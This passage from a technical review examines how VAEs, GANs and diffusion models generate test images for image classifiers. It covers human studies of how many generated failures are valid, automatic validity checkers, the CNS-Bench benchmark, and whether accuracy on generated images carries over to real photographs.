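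Two simple experiments could test whether blur causes the classifier's uncertainty. One is to blur clear, real 4s and 9s as much as the VAE's reconstructions and see whether the classifier's confidence falls. The other is to sharpen the ambiguous samples and see whether the classifier remains uncertain. People could also name the digit in each sample. If nearly everyone sees a 4, the classifier's uncertainty is a weakness, whether or not blur is the cause. If people split evenly between 4 and 9, the classifier's probabilities should be evenly split too.

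### Sharp images near the boundary

Later work shows that a GAN can produce images near a decision boundary if the search is more directed. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool that uses StyleGAN. This GAN first converts its random code into a second code with a separate part for each layer of the generator. The early parts tend to control shape, the middle ones texture, and the last ones colour.

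Mimicry generates an image of one class, looks up the class to which the classifier gives the second-highest probability, and generates an image of that class as well. It then mixes the two codes layer by layer,

w′ = κ w₀ + (1 − κ) w₁

where w₀ belongs to the first image, w₁ belongs to the second, and κ can differ from layer to layer. An evolutionary search adjusts κ until the classifier is close to evenly divided. On MNIST and four other data sets, Weißl and colleagues found images closer to the boundary than two earlier methods did, one of them based on SINVAD's search of a VAE, and human assessors judged more of Mimicry's images valid.

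This is consistent with the result in *Bayes-TrEx*. StyleGAN usually wouldn't produce a mixture of two classes' codes on its own, so Mimicry can reach near-boundary images to which the generator gives almost no probability. A sampler weighted by the prior would rarely draw them.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, provide evidence that not all such images are ambiguous to people. They added truncation, which moves a code w towards the average code w̄:

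w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

A smaller ψ typically makes images more realistic, less varied and easier for a classifier to recognise with confidence. For MNIST, people looked at 25 images at which the classifier's prediction had just changed and judged whether each one still plausibly showed the intended digit. They accepted 11 of the 25 without truncation and 20 with ψ = 0.6. In those 20 cases, the classifier misclassified a legible digit, so neither blur nor ambiguity explains the error well.

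Each of these images had to remain very similar to one that the classifier got right, so some may have received their new label because of small irregularities rather than a change of shape that a person would notice. Those images would be evidence that the classifier is fragile, which is a real fault but not the same as confusing two digits.

### Leaving a class out

*Bayes-TrEx* also uses a generator to look for confident errors without labelling each image. The generator is trained on every class except one, such as trousers, and the search then looks for generated images that the classifier confidently calls trousers. If the generator really can't produce images of trousers, the classifier is wrong about every image the search finds.

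The search sometimes failed. With clothing from Fashion-MNIST, it did not find images that the classifier would label as trousers with high confidence. In CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes containing simple solids, the search for "2 cylinders" reached a confidence of only 0.545. Such failures could be a good sign for the classifier, or they could mean that the generator produces nothing resembling the missing class or that the sampler got stuck.

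A success is not conclusive either, because the generator may still be able to produce a class that was withheld from its training. In *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI*, Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues (2020) trained a VAE on photographs of facial expressions without any surprised faces, then searched its codes for images that a classifier would label as surprised. The resulting faces did look surprised, and the same happened with happy faces. An open mouth and raised eyebrows can each occur in other expressions, and the VAE could combine them. A digit generator trained without 7s might similarly produce a 7, perhaps from the top of a 5 and the stem of a 9. A tester who counted this as an error because the generator was trained without 7s would be mistaken.

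The paper shows only a few of these faces, so we can't tell from them how often this happens, but they are enough to show that someone has to look at each supposed error. Withholding a class still reduces the work, because the checker only has to decide whether the images the search returned show the missing class.

The reverse test withholds classes from the classifier. The generator draws images of these unfamiliar classes, and the search looks for those that the classifier confidently assigns to a familiar one. An ordinary classifier has to divide all its probability among the classes it knows, so its answer will always be wrong, but its confidence varies. The dispute over the correct label largely disappears, since any confident answer is a mistake as long as the image shows an unfamiliar class. This fault also differs from misreading a 3, and a classifier that has seen only a fixed list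 of classes has not been trained to avoid it.

### Confidence after domain adaptation

*Bayes-TrEx* examines domain adaptation, which adjusts a classifier trained on one kind of image to work on another, without labels for the new kind. For a classifier trained on a different set of digits, adaptation improved accuracy on MNIST images from 61% to 71%.

The researchers then searched for MNIST-like digits that each classifier classified with high confidence, and labelled ten per class by hand. The adapted classifier was more accurate overall, but on these images it was right only a little over 70% of the time, compared with about 80% for the original.

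The two results are compatible, as an example shows in which only the overall accuracies are real and the other figures are invented. Suppose the original classifier is confident about 30% of images, and is right on 80% of those and 53% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 61%. If the adapted classifier is confident about 90% of images, and is right on 72% of those and 62% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 71%. Adaptation may have made the adapted classifier confident about the new images in general, whether or not it had learned to recognise them.

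I would treat the gap as a hypothesis to check. With ten images for each of ten classes, each percentage comes from about 100 images, so the standard error of the difference is about six percentage points, and the gap is less than ten. Successive steps of a random walk also tend to resemble each other, which would increase the uncertainty. MNIST has real labels, so this question doesn't strictly require a search. One could instead measure each classifier's accuracy on the test images it is most confident about, using many more examples and no generator.

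### What a search costs and what it can request

Each step of the sampler in *Bayes-TrEx* took 1.18 seconds on MNIST, so a run of 2,000 steps took about 39 minutes. The method is limited to generators with short codes, and the codes here had only five numbers. Their length may help explain the VAE's poor FID, since five numbers can encode little of the detail in handwriting.

Finding a single image can be much faster. Barbalau and colleagues start with 50 random codes, keep the ten whose images come closest to the requested prediction, add random changes to them, and repeat. Each change also includes part of the previous one, so the search tends to continue in a direction that has worked. In tests on facial expressions, each run ended when the classifier was more than 95% confident:

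| Search method | Successful runs out of 1,000 | Classifier calls per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 955 | 378 | 3.77 s |
| Evolutionary search | 1,000 | 323 | 0.14 s |
| Evolutionary search with momentum | 1,000 | 263 | 0.12 s |

Most of the speed comes from testing many codes at once and not calculating gradients. Like the particle swarm in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, this search needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works with a random forest. But it doesn't use the prior. The starting codes are spread evenly between −5 and 5, so 40% of their numbers lie outside −3 to 3, where numbers from a standard Gaussian rarely fall. The search may therefore start and end with codes that the decoder was never trained to turn into faces.

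Once trained, VAEX generates each image in one pass, so conditioning takes less computation than searching when a tester wants many images for one classifier. Searching takes less when comparing several classifiers, because they can all use the same generator. Sharing a generator also rules out differences between generators as a cause of differing results, as in the hair-colour study, where both classifiers used the same VAE. With two copies of VAEX, each trained on its own classifier's outputs, both the classifiers and the generators would differ.

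A search can also find kinds of images that a conditional generator has had little chance to learn. At the rate found in the MNIST test set, a training set of 60,000 images would contain about 70 ambiguous ones, too few to teach a generator what to draw for each of the 45 pairs of digits. A search doesn't need such examples, because it runs the classifier on every candidate. It could also look for images on which two classifiers disagree. A search can check whether the classifier gives the chosen prediction and continue until it does, whereas VAEX usually left the classifier's prediction unchanged at its most faithful setting.

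Joshi and colleagues also recorded a classifier's confidence on the intermediate image at each step for about 4,000 faces, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each record. The curve's midpoint shows how much the image had to change before the prediction did, and its steepness shows how abruptly the prediction changed. With two hair-colour classifiers of different architectures, blond men tended to lie close to the boundary. Overall accuracy would not have revealed this, because the data contain so few of them. But the distances depend on the VAE. If it redraws blond men badly, their curves may start from an image that is already harder to classify than the photograph.

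With both approaches, it is still hard to tell whether a pattern in the generated examples comes from the classifier or the generator. Barbalau and colleagues also searched for census records that a random forest would confidently assign to the high-income class. All the records they found described men born in the United States, which they present as a sign of bias. But the VAE that generated the records was trained on the same census, where most high earners were American men, so it would tend to produce those details whether or not the forest used them. Changing only the sex or the country in each record and running the forest again would show whether the forest used that detail.

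Their results with film reviews need less interpretation. A search for text that a classifier would confidently label negative returned the sentence "the film is not that bad". A reader can see that this is at worst mild praise, so the classifier is wrong regardless of how the sentence was produced.

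## How often generated test images are invalid: studies from 2022 to 2026

When a search stops because a classifier didn't give the intended class, a person still has to decide whether the classifier was wrong. Since 2022, researchers have collected such judgments for several generators at once. They ask whether each image belongs to the task's domain and whether it still shows its intended class. Software-testing papers usually call an image "valid" if it meets the first condition, whether or not it meets the second. "In-domain" is a clearer term, because an error counts against a classifier only if the image meets both conditions.

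### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared five programs that generate test images. Each starts from an image with a known class and alters it until the classifier's prediction changes:

- DeepXplore changes the brightness or adds patches of pixels.
- DLFuzz adds faint noise.
- SINVAD, by Kang and colleagues, changes one number at a time in a VAE's code. For ImageNet, a GAN took the place of the VAE.
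- Feature Perturbations changes the values in the early layers of a GAN.
- DeepJanus traces a digit as a set of curves, moves their control points and redraws it.

Each program produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all starting from 5s. For ImageNet each produced 20, all starting from pizzas, except DeepJanus, which has no way to trace a photograph. Two people then looked at each image, 220 people in all. For digits, they chose one of the ten classes or said that the image was not a digit. For ImageNet, the choices were pizza, the classifier's prediction, another real object, or no real object. Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two people disagreed about the domain. Among the in-domain images, they then counted how many had kept their original class:

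| Generator | MNIST, in-domain | MNIST, label kept | SVHN, in-domain | SVHN, label kept | ImageNet, in-domain | ImageNet, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

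SINVAD's results on SVHN show why both questions matter. The two assessors agreed that 67 of the 100 images were in-domain, but only 9% of those, about six images, still looked like a 5. People therefore confirmed only about six of the 100 reported failures as errors. The search is designed to lower the classifier's confidence in "5", and turning the 5 into another digit is an effective way to do that, but even a perfect classifier would then change its answer.

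Some of the loss of validity on SVHN may come from the photographs themselves. DLFuzz's noise is too faint to change a digit, and people read 99% of its MNIST images as 5s. They read only half of its SVHN images as 5s, perhaps because the photographs are small and often include neighbouring digits. Ratings of the unaltered photographs would show how much of the loss this explains. It can't explain all of SINVAD's loss, because SINVAD's 9% on SVHN is far below DLFuzz's 50%.

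Dropping the disputed images also makes some rates less certain than they look. For SINVAD on ImageNet, the assessors agreed on only 10 of the 20 images and put 6 of those in the domain. Depending on the other 10, the true rate could be from 30% to 80%. The "83% label kept" figure means five images out of six. Riccio and Tonella suspect that SINVAD did badly here because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training.

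### Using a VAE to check images automatically

A VAE trained on digits reconstructs digits better than it does other images, such as shoes, so one can try to detect out-of-domain images automatically by rejecting those with a large reconstruction error. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduced a checker of this kind, later named DAIV. Its decoder returns a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel, and the score is the probability of the original image under those distributions. To set the threshold for MNIST, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa scored real digits and clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, and chose the value that best separated the two.

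Another checker, SelfOracle, sets its threshold using the training images instead of pictures of clothing. It fits a probability distribution to the training images' reconstruction errors and sets the threshold at the value that only a chosen share of those errors would exceed. That share was 0.01% in the 2022 study.

Dola and colleagues applied their checker to images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third generator, and it rejected 42% of them on average. When they added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective, DeepXplore generated 5.6 times as many MNIST images that the checker accepted. Because the same VAE was used to guide the search and to check the results, this doesn't show that people would have accepted more of the images.

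Riccio and Tonella did compare the checkers with people. They report 78% agreement and call this a good match. The underlying counts are less encouraging. The table below pools them over all the generators:

| Data set | Images on which people agreed | In-domain according to people | DAIV agreed with people | SelfOracle agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 478 | 96% | 67% | 83% |
| SVHN | 366 | 81% | 70% | 76% |
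| ImageNet | 70 | 91% | 91% | 91% |

A program that accepted every image would have agreed with people 96%, 81% and 91% of the time, so neither checker beat it on any data set. On ImageNet, both checkers did accept every image. (SelfOracle's MNIST figure may be slightly too high, because another table in the paper has it accepting only 85% of DLFuzz's digits, not all of them.)

The checkers were least useful for images from VAEs and GANs. People agreed that 26 of the images from SINVAD and Feature Perturbations were out of domain, and both checkers accepted all 26. This is understandable because a VAE can redraw almost anything made of familiar strokes and textures, and a generator trained on the same data mostly produces familiar strokes and textures, even when they don't form a digit.

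DAIV also often rejected valid images. It rejected 59 of DLFuzz's 99 undisputed MNIST images, although people recognised every one of them as a digit. MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so even a little grey noise raises the reconstruction error. Many of the images counted in the earlier study's 42% were therefore probably legible.

More varied data make the threshold harder to set. Dola and colleagues avoided CIFAR-10 because a VAE trained on its images of animals and vehicles can assign a higher probability to images of house numbers than to its training images.

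Even an ideal checker of this type would miss changes of class, because it could easily redraw a 5 that has turned into a clean 6. Sivakumar and colleagues used an object detector that checks for the requested class, but its results matched human judgments on only 75% of images.

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of telling valid test images from invalid ones, using 6,493 photographs of power-line equipment with artificial rain, fog or snow, and 1,574 altered CIFAR-10 pictures. Combining a VAE's reconstruction error with 12 other measures was on average 15 percentage points more accurate than using the reconstruction error alone.

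They also let the program pass images with uncertain results to a person. It reached 96% accuracy on both datasets when people labelled 19.5% of the power-line images and 48.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. That accuracy counts the human labels as correct, so the program was wrong on about 5% of the power-line images and 8% of the CIFAR-10 images it labelled by itself. Most of the 13 measures compare an altered image with its original, so they can't be used on an image decoded from a random code, which has no original.

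### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models with the same search

The generators in the 2022 study differed in their search methods as well as in how they drew images. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used one search with three kinds of generator. The search works as follows:

1. Start from a code whose image the classifier gets right, and make 25 slightly different copies of the code.
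2. Decode them, and for each image subtract the classifier's highest probability for any other class from its probability for the expected class.
3. If the result is negative for any image, the classifier has misclassified it, so stop and keep that image.
4. Otherwise keep the ten codes with the lowest results, combine random pairs of them, add noise, and go back to step 2, for up to 250 rounds.

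The VAEs had no label input and started from the codes of real test images. The GANs received the class as a label, and the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, received it in a text prompt. Each generator got 100 starting codes per task. Two people judged each misclassified image, and 364 people took part in total.

The table gives the results with the larger of two amounts of noise. In each cell, the first number is how many misclassified images the search found, the second how many of those both people placed in the domain, and the third how many also kept their label:

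| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| SVHN | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

Across the five tasks combined, people confirmed 30% of the failures from VAEs, 30% of those from GANs and 38% of those from diffusion models. The number of failures alone would have been a poor measure of real errors, since the diffusion model produced a failure from nearly every starting code on SVHN, but people confirmed only 4 of the 95 as errors.

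The VAE did well on MNIST, where it produced 36 confirmed errors, three times as many as the diffusion model and nearly as many as the GAN. On the more complex data sets, its main problem was that the classifier often failed to recognise the VAE's versions of real test images, which it had to do before the search could begin. It recognised 99 of 100 images on MNIST, 66 on SVHN, 39 on CIFAR-10 and only 14 for ImageNet's teddy bears. The ImageNet classifier is right on just 75% of photographs, so it would have missed some of the originals too, but most of the failures must come from the VAE.

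Nine of the VAE's 14 misclassified teddy bears kept their label, a higher share than for the diffusion model. The search needed only 1.4 rounds on average and hardly changed the images, so the classifier must already have been close to misclassifying them. These may still be genuine errors, since people could see a bear, but they probably have more to do with how the classifier handles blur than with how it handles teddy bears.

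The diffusion model did much better on photographs, with 37 confirmed errors on CIFAR-10 compared with 5 for the GAN. (The paper's text gives the difference, 32, as a ratio ("32×"). The actual ratio is about 7.) Part of this lead comes from pretraining, because Maryam and colleagues adapted an existing Stable Diffusion model but trained the VAEs only on the classifier's own data. The result therefore compares available tools rather than architectures under equal conditions.

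Diffusion models also take far longer to generate images. On MNIST, the VAE took 0.27 milliseconds per image and the diffusion model took 961 milliseconds. At 25 images per round, generating the images for a search of average length took about 0.4 seconds with the VAE and about 11 minutes with the diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, it took about 1.2 seconds with the VAE and about 11 minutes with the diffusion model.

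Which model needs less human inspection depends on the dataset. On MNIST, someone had to inspect about 3 of the VAE's failures to find one confirmed error, compared with 7 of the diffusion model's. On CIFAR-10, the figures were about 10 for the VAE and 2 for the diffusion model. If an inspection takes two seconds, as it did for Byun and colleagues, the VAE takes much less total time per confirmed error, even on CIFAR-10. But its CIFAR-10 images are blurred, so collecting more of them won't reveal the errors a classifier makes on clear photographs.

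Other human ratings show a similar decline for VAEs. Weißl and colleagues, who introduced Mimicry (the search that mixes two StyleGAN codes), asked about 20 people per data set which classes they recognised in each image. For SINVAD's images, the share of answers that named at least one class fell from 79% on MNIST to 67% on SVHN and 59% on CIFAR-10. It rose to 71% on ImageNet, which the researchers attribute to SINVAD only blurring the original photographs, so that the object remained recognisable.

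Newer methods can keep the label more often. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) attach a small network to a diffusion model and use the classifier's gradients to adjust that network separately for each test image. In a survey on ten ImageNet classes, people judged that 79% of the resulting images had kept their label, compared with 46% for the diffusion search from the 2024 benchmark and 29% for Mimicry.

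The 46% is weak evidence because it appears to rest on only four images, two of pizzas and two of teddy bears. In the 2024 benchmark's own ratings, 109 of 160 such images (68%) kept their label. Agreement between the raters in the 2026 survey was also only fair (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Giving up variety for validity

A tester can also get more valid images by generating more typical ones, as Merabishvili and colleagues did with truncation, which moves each code toward the average code. The lower the factor ψ, the closer the codes move to the average, and ψ = 1 leaves them unchanged.

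One method combines truncation with Mimicry's mixing of two classes' codes to find the smallest amount of mixing that changes the classifier's prediction. An adaptive version starts each code with the truncation parameter ψ at 1 and lowers it only until the image is acceptable. A simpler method lowers ψ until the prediction changes, without mixing codes.

For each setting, two annotators judged 25 images on which the prediction had changed. The table gives the number they accepted and the variety of the accepted images, measured by LPIPS, an average distance between images that is meant to follow human perception:

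| Method | MNIST, accepted | MNIST, variety | Fashion-MNIST, accepted | Fashion-MNIST, variety | CIFAR-10, accepted | CIFAR-10, variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 11 | 0.194 | 23 | 0.240 | 13 | 0.424 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 24 | 0.166 | 17 | 0.383 |
| Mixing, adaptive ψ | 15 | 0.252 | 22 | 0.214 | 13 | 0.421 |
| Truncation only | 19 | 0.156 | 25 | 0.227 | 16 | 0.386 |

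With ψ = 0.6, the annotators accepted nearly twice as many MNIST digits, but the digits were 22% less varied. That increase is unlikely to be due to chance. With 25 images per setting, the difference between 13 and 17 on CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance.

The adaptive version reduced the search effort on two of the data sets. On MNIST it needed 161 starting codes to find its 25 images, compared with 455 at ψ = 0.6, and the accepted images were also more varied. On CIFAR-10 it was almost no better than mixing without truncation.

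The paper also reports a "fault rate" for each setting, which is the number of accepted images divided by the number of starting codes. For MNIST without truncation, it was 11/504, or 2.2%. This rate measures how productive the search was, not how often the classifier makes errors. According to the abstract, mixing gives a higher rate than truncation alone, but on Fashion-MNIST truncation alone had by far the highest rate, at 27% (25 accepted images from 93 codes), compared with 13% for the best version of mixing.

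The annotators knew the intended class and only had to say whether the image was a valid example of it. This probably led them to accept more borderline images than if they had been asked to pick a class from a list, as people were in the 2022 and 2024 surveys.

A CVAE allows the same trade-off. Its average code is zero, so truncating a code means multiplying it by ψ. A typical code of 32 numbers has a length of about 5.7, and ψ = 0.6 shortens it to 3.4. Fewer than one in 2,000 random codes are that short. The images would mostly be typical examples of their class, so a tester would learn little about the unusual handwriting on which a good classifier is most likely to fail.

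### Why keeping only the disagreements collects the generator's mistakes

All three studies examined only images that the classifier had "misclassified". Mislabeled images are much more likely than correctly labeled ones to be in this group, because a good classifier's predictions differ from nearly every wrong label and from very few right ones.

In an invented example, a generator draws the wrong digit on 2% of requests, and a classifier correctly names the digit shown in 99% of images. Among 10,000 images, 200 show the wrong digit, and the classifier disagrees with the request on about 198 of them. It also misreads 1% of the other 9,800, or 98 images. The generator's mistakes therefore cause about two thirds of the roughly 296 disagreements, even though it makes them on only 2% of requests.

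A better classifier makes the collection worse. If it misreads only 0.1% of images, there are about 10 real errors and 200 false alarms, so 95% of the disagreements are the generator's fault. In general, if the generator is wrong at a rate m and the classifier at a rate e, and both are small, the share of false alarms is roughly

m / (m + e)

The raw totals also hide most of the improvement. Disagreements fall only from 296 to 210, while real errors fall from 98 to 10.

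A person can correct for this by checking a random sample of the disagreements. If they check 100 of the 296 and confirm 33 as real errors, the estimate for all 296 is 98 real errors, with a standard error of about 11.

Byun's MNIST figures fit this pattern. In a random sample from a retrained CVAE, 2.4% of images were invalid, whereas people had rejected 34% of the disagreements collected in 2020.

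The effect also means that checking a sample of all generated images doesn't show how many of the failures are valid. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a system that edits photographs with a diffusion model and a language model. People checked 300 pictures chosen at random from all its edited ImageNet pictures, and 299 had kept their label. If a classifier misread 10% of the pictures that kept their label, about 3% of the disagreements would be false alarms, but if it misread 0.3%, about half would be.

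With random sampling, mislabelled images appear only as often as the generator normally makes mistakes. A search can produce them more often because it moves towards any code whose image the classifier doesn't recognise as the requested digit. These include codes that produce the wrong digit, which random sampling would almost never draw. A generator that passes inspection on random samples can therefore still produce mostly mislabelled images when a search chooses its codes.

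## Whether results on generated images carry over to real ones: CNS-Bench and later evidence

Even when people have checked every generated image, a classifier's score on those images may poorly predict its score on real ones. Byun's CVAE digits, for example, were much easier to classify than real digits. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine this gap with newer generators and with photographs.

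### Adding snow by degrees

*CNS-Bench* tests ImageNet classifiers on pictures that gradually become snowier, foggier or more like a cartoon. It covers 14 such changes, six of weather and eight of style, in 100 classes. The images come from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which draws many objects rather differently from ImageNet's photographs. The developers therefore fitted a new "word" for each class that, when included in the prompt, makes the model imitate that class's photographs. This lowered the FID from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised a standard classifier's accuracy on the images from 68% to 74%.

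For each class and each change, they then trained a LoRA adapter, a compact set of adjustments to the diffusion model's weights. If θ stands for the original weights and s for the strength of the change, the altered model uses

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

Training fits the adjustments to the difference between two prompts, such as "fox" and "fox in heavy snow". At s = 0 the model generates an ordinary fox, and the benchmark raises s in steps of 0.5 up to 2.5. All six versions start from the same random noise, and the adapter stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the layout forms, so the fox usually keeps its pose as the snow increases.

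Equal increases in s do not always change the image by equal amounts. By an automatic measure, raising s by 0.5 strengthened the intended change in only 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the change in 24% of images at s = 1 and in 84% at s = 2.5.

### Removing images that lost their class

A strong change can erase the object. The developers measured how often this happens by adding snow or a cartoon style to 2,966 scenes whose unaltered versions had passed an automatic check. At s = 2.5, only 2,110 (71%) still clearly showed their class. Two people judged each of the roughly 2,700 hardest images, and the rest counted as valid because classifiers had recognised them.

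These labels were used to test an automatic filter made of four checks. Two use CLIP to measure how well the image matches the class name, one with the name of the change added and one without. The other two compare the altered image with the unaltered one, using features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. The filter discards an image that fails at least two checks. It caught 88% of the images that had lost their class and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. A filter that relied only on CLIP's match with the text caught 90% but wrongly discarded 36%. Many of the good images it discarded were hard to classify, so classifiers looked more robust on the images it kept than on those kept after human labelling.

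The benchmark keeps 32,028 of 70,000 scenes, each at all six strengths of change. In a final check, people found 3 of 300 randomly chosen images that did not show their class. The share across the whole benchmark could be as high as about 3%, and it is probably higher among images with the strongest changes, which made up only about 50 of the 300.

### Rankings and failure points

The developers tested more than 40 classifiers. The table gives the accuracy of four of them on ImageNet's validation photographs and on the generated images, averaged over all 14 changes:

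| Classifier | Photographs | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.5% | 90% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.7% | 89% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 73% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.8% | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.7% | 87% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 81% |

As the amount of snow increases, ConvNeXt goes from six points ahead of CLIP to two points behind it. Averaging over all strengths or testing only one amount of snow would hide this change. With the painting style, an ordinary vision transformer did better than the other architectures at low strength but worse at high strength.

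CLIP's small decline may be partly due to the filter. Three of the four checks use CLIP, so the strongly altered images that remain tend to be ones CLIP still recognises. The developers kept ImageNet-trained networks out of the filter to avoid favouring the classifiers under test, but those classifiers included several versions of CLIP and DINOv2. The painting result does not depend on comparing CLIP or DINOv2 with the other models, so it is better evidence that rankings change.

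The first two rows are more relevant to whether results carry over to photographs. ResNet-152 is ten points more accurate than ResNet-18 on photographs, but the two are almost level on generated images at every strength, so someone choosing between them from the generated images alone would have no reason to prefer ResNet-152. The choice of classes may partly explain the mismatch, since the photographs cover all 1,000 classes and the benchmark only 100. The developers found that their 100 classes made the initial accuracy too high, although the decline with snow and cartoon style was similar for all 1,000. The filter may also have removed the unusual views on which a larger network does better.

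Graded changes also give each image a failure point, the smallest s at which the classifier gets it wrong. Failures accumulated gradually with snow, but most failures with the cartoon style came at around s = 1.5. The developers suggest that classifiers may switch abruptly to "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. If so, the correct label is debatable in some of these failures, since a cartoon of a fox could reasonably be labelled as either a fox or a comic book.

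### Real bad weather

The developers compared generated weather with real weather using OOD-CV, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object under difficult conditions. They trained a ResNet-50 on its ordinary photographs and tested it on the bad-weather photographs and on generated images of the same objects. Accuracy on the generated images stayed near 95% up to s = 1.5 and then declined, fastest in fog. Accuracy on the 500 real bad-weather photographs was 68.4%, lower than at any strength of the generated weather.

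The developers say the photographs are harder for reasons other than weather, such as noise, low resolution and objects partly out of view. That is plausible, but the generated weather may also be too mild, or the generator may draw objects too clearly. Testing on good-weather photographs from the same source would help to separate these explanations. If accuracy on those were also near 70%, the weather would explain little of the gap.

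The developers also trained a ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of generated images and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R, a collection of real paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions, but fell from 80.2% to 78.1% on ordinary photographs. The generated styles evidently share something useful with real ones, but this doesn't show that a classifier's error rate is similar on both.

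### Classifiers trained on generated images

Training gives another way to compare generated and real images. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, had 13 text-to-image models draw 200 ImageNet classes, 500 images of each, from prompts that contained only the class name. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on each model's images, then tested it on new images from the same model and on real photographs. Five of the results were:

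| Source of training images | Accuracy on images from the same source | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 83.2% | 30.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium (2024) | 94.6% | 38.9% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 97.9% | 9.9% |

The same network trained on photographs correctly classified 73.0% of real test photographs. The newer models make better-looking images and follow prompts more closely, but they tend to produce less varied images of each class, often with one object in the middle of a plain or blurred background. A classifier can learn to separate such images almost perfectly without learning to classify cluttered photographs.

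Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this narrowing with density and coverage, which both use small neighbourhoods around real images in a network's feature space. Density reflects how many generated images fall inside these neighbourhoods, and coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. Many of the generators that trained poor classifiers had high density and low coverage, meaning that their images clustered around a few kinds of photograph. Generating images from detailed captions of real photographs raised coverage and made the resulting classifiers more accurate on photographs.

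The VAE inside many of these generators loses fine detail, but this explains little of the drop to 45.5%. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the VAE of Stable Diffusion 1.5 before training a classifier on them, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%. The loss was larger, from 51.6% to 37.6%, for a classifier restricted to fine detail.

These results come from classifiers trained on generated images, whereas most of the earlier tests used classifiers trained on real ones. The 9.9% for Qwen-Image therefore doesn't mean that a classifier trained on photographs would do badly on Qwen's pictures. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that such classifiers did comparatively well on generated images, and that newer generators' images were increasingly easy for them. *GenSyn10* (2026) reports a similar result for small pictures, with classifiers trained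 on real CIFAR-10 photographs reaching up to 96.86% on images from three modern generators. Such high agreement suggests that most of the requested labels are right, but it also means that a test with these images may miss errors the classifier makes on photographs.

Low coverage limits what such a test can measure. Suppose generated images resemble 60% of real photographs, and a classifier errs on 2% of both the generated images and the photographs they resemble. Its error rate on the other 40% of photographs could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so its error rate on all photographs could be anywhere from 1.2% (0.6 × 2%) to 41.2% (1.2% + 40%). Generating more images of the same kind would not narrow this range.

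Generators trained on the task's own data can do much better. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025), classifiers trained only on images from fine-tuned diffusion models did surprisingly well on real test images, even for the group on which they were least accurate. A CVAE trained on the same data set as the classifier is similar to these generators in that respect, but it may not draw every class equally well. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 captured some classes more faithfully than others. If a classifier makes more errors on generated cats than on generated trucks, the reason may be that the generator draws cats less faithfully.

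### Easy to tell apart, yet still informative

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, tried to match the content of generated and real images as closely as possible. They had a vision-language model describe each of 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then gave the descriptions to four recent generators. A network trained to tell the 32,200 resulting images from the photographs did so with very high accuracy, although many of the generated images look photorealistic to people.

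A classifier could therefore behave differently on generated images and photographs. To show that such a classifier exists, Odunlami and colleagues trained networks on generated images with correct labels and photographs with reversed labels. One network misclassified at most 0.5% of generated images but 99.25% of photographs, so anyone who tested it only on generated images would have thought it excellent.

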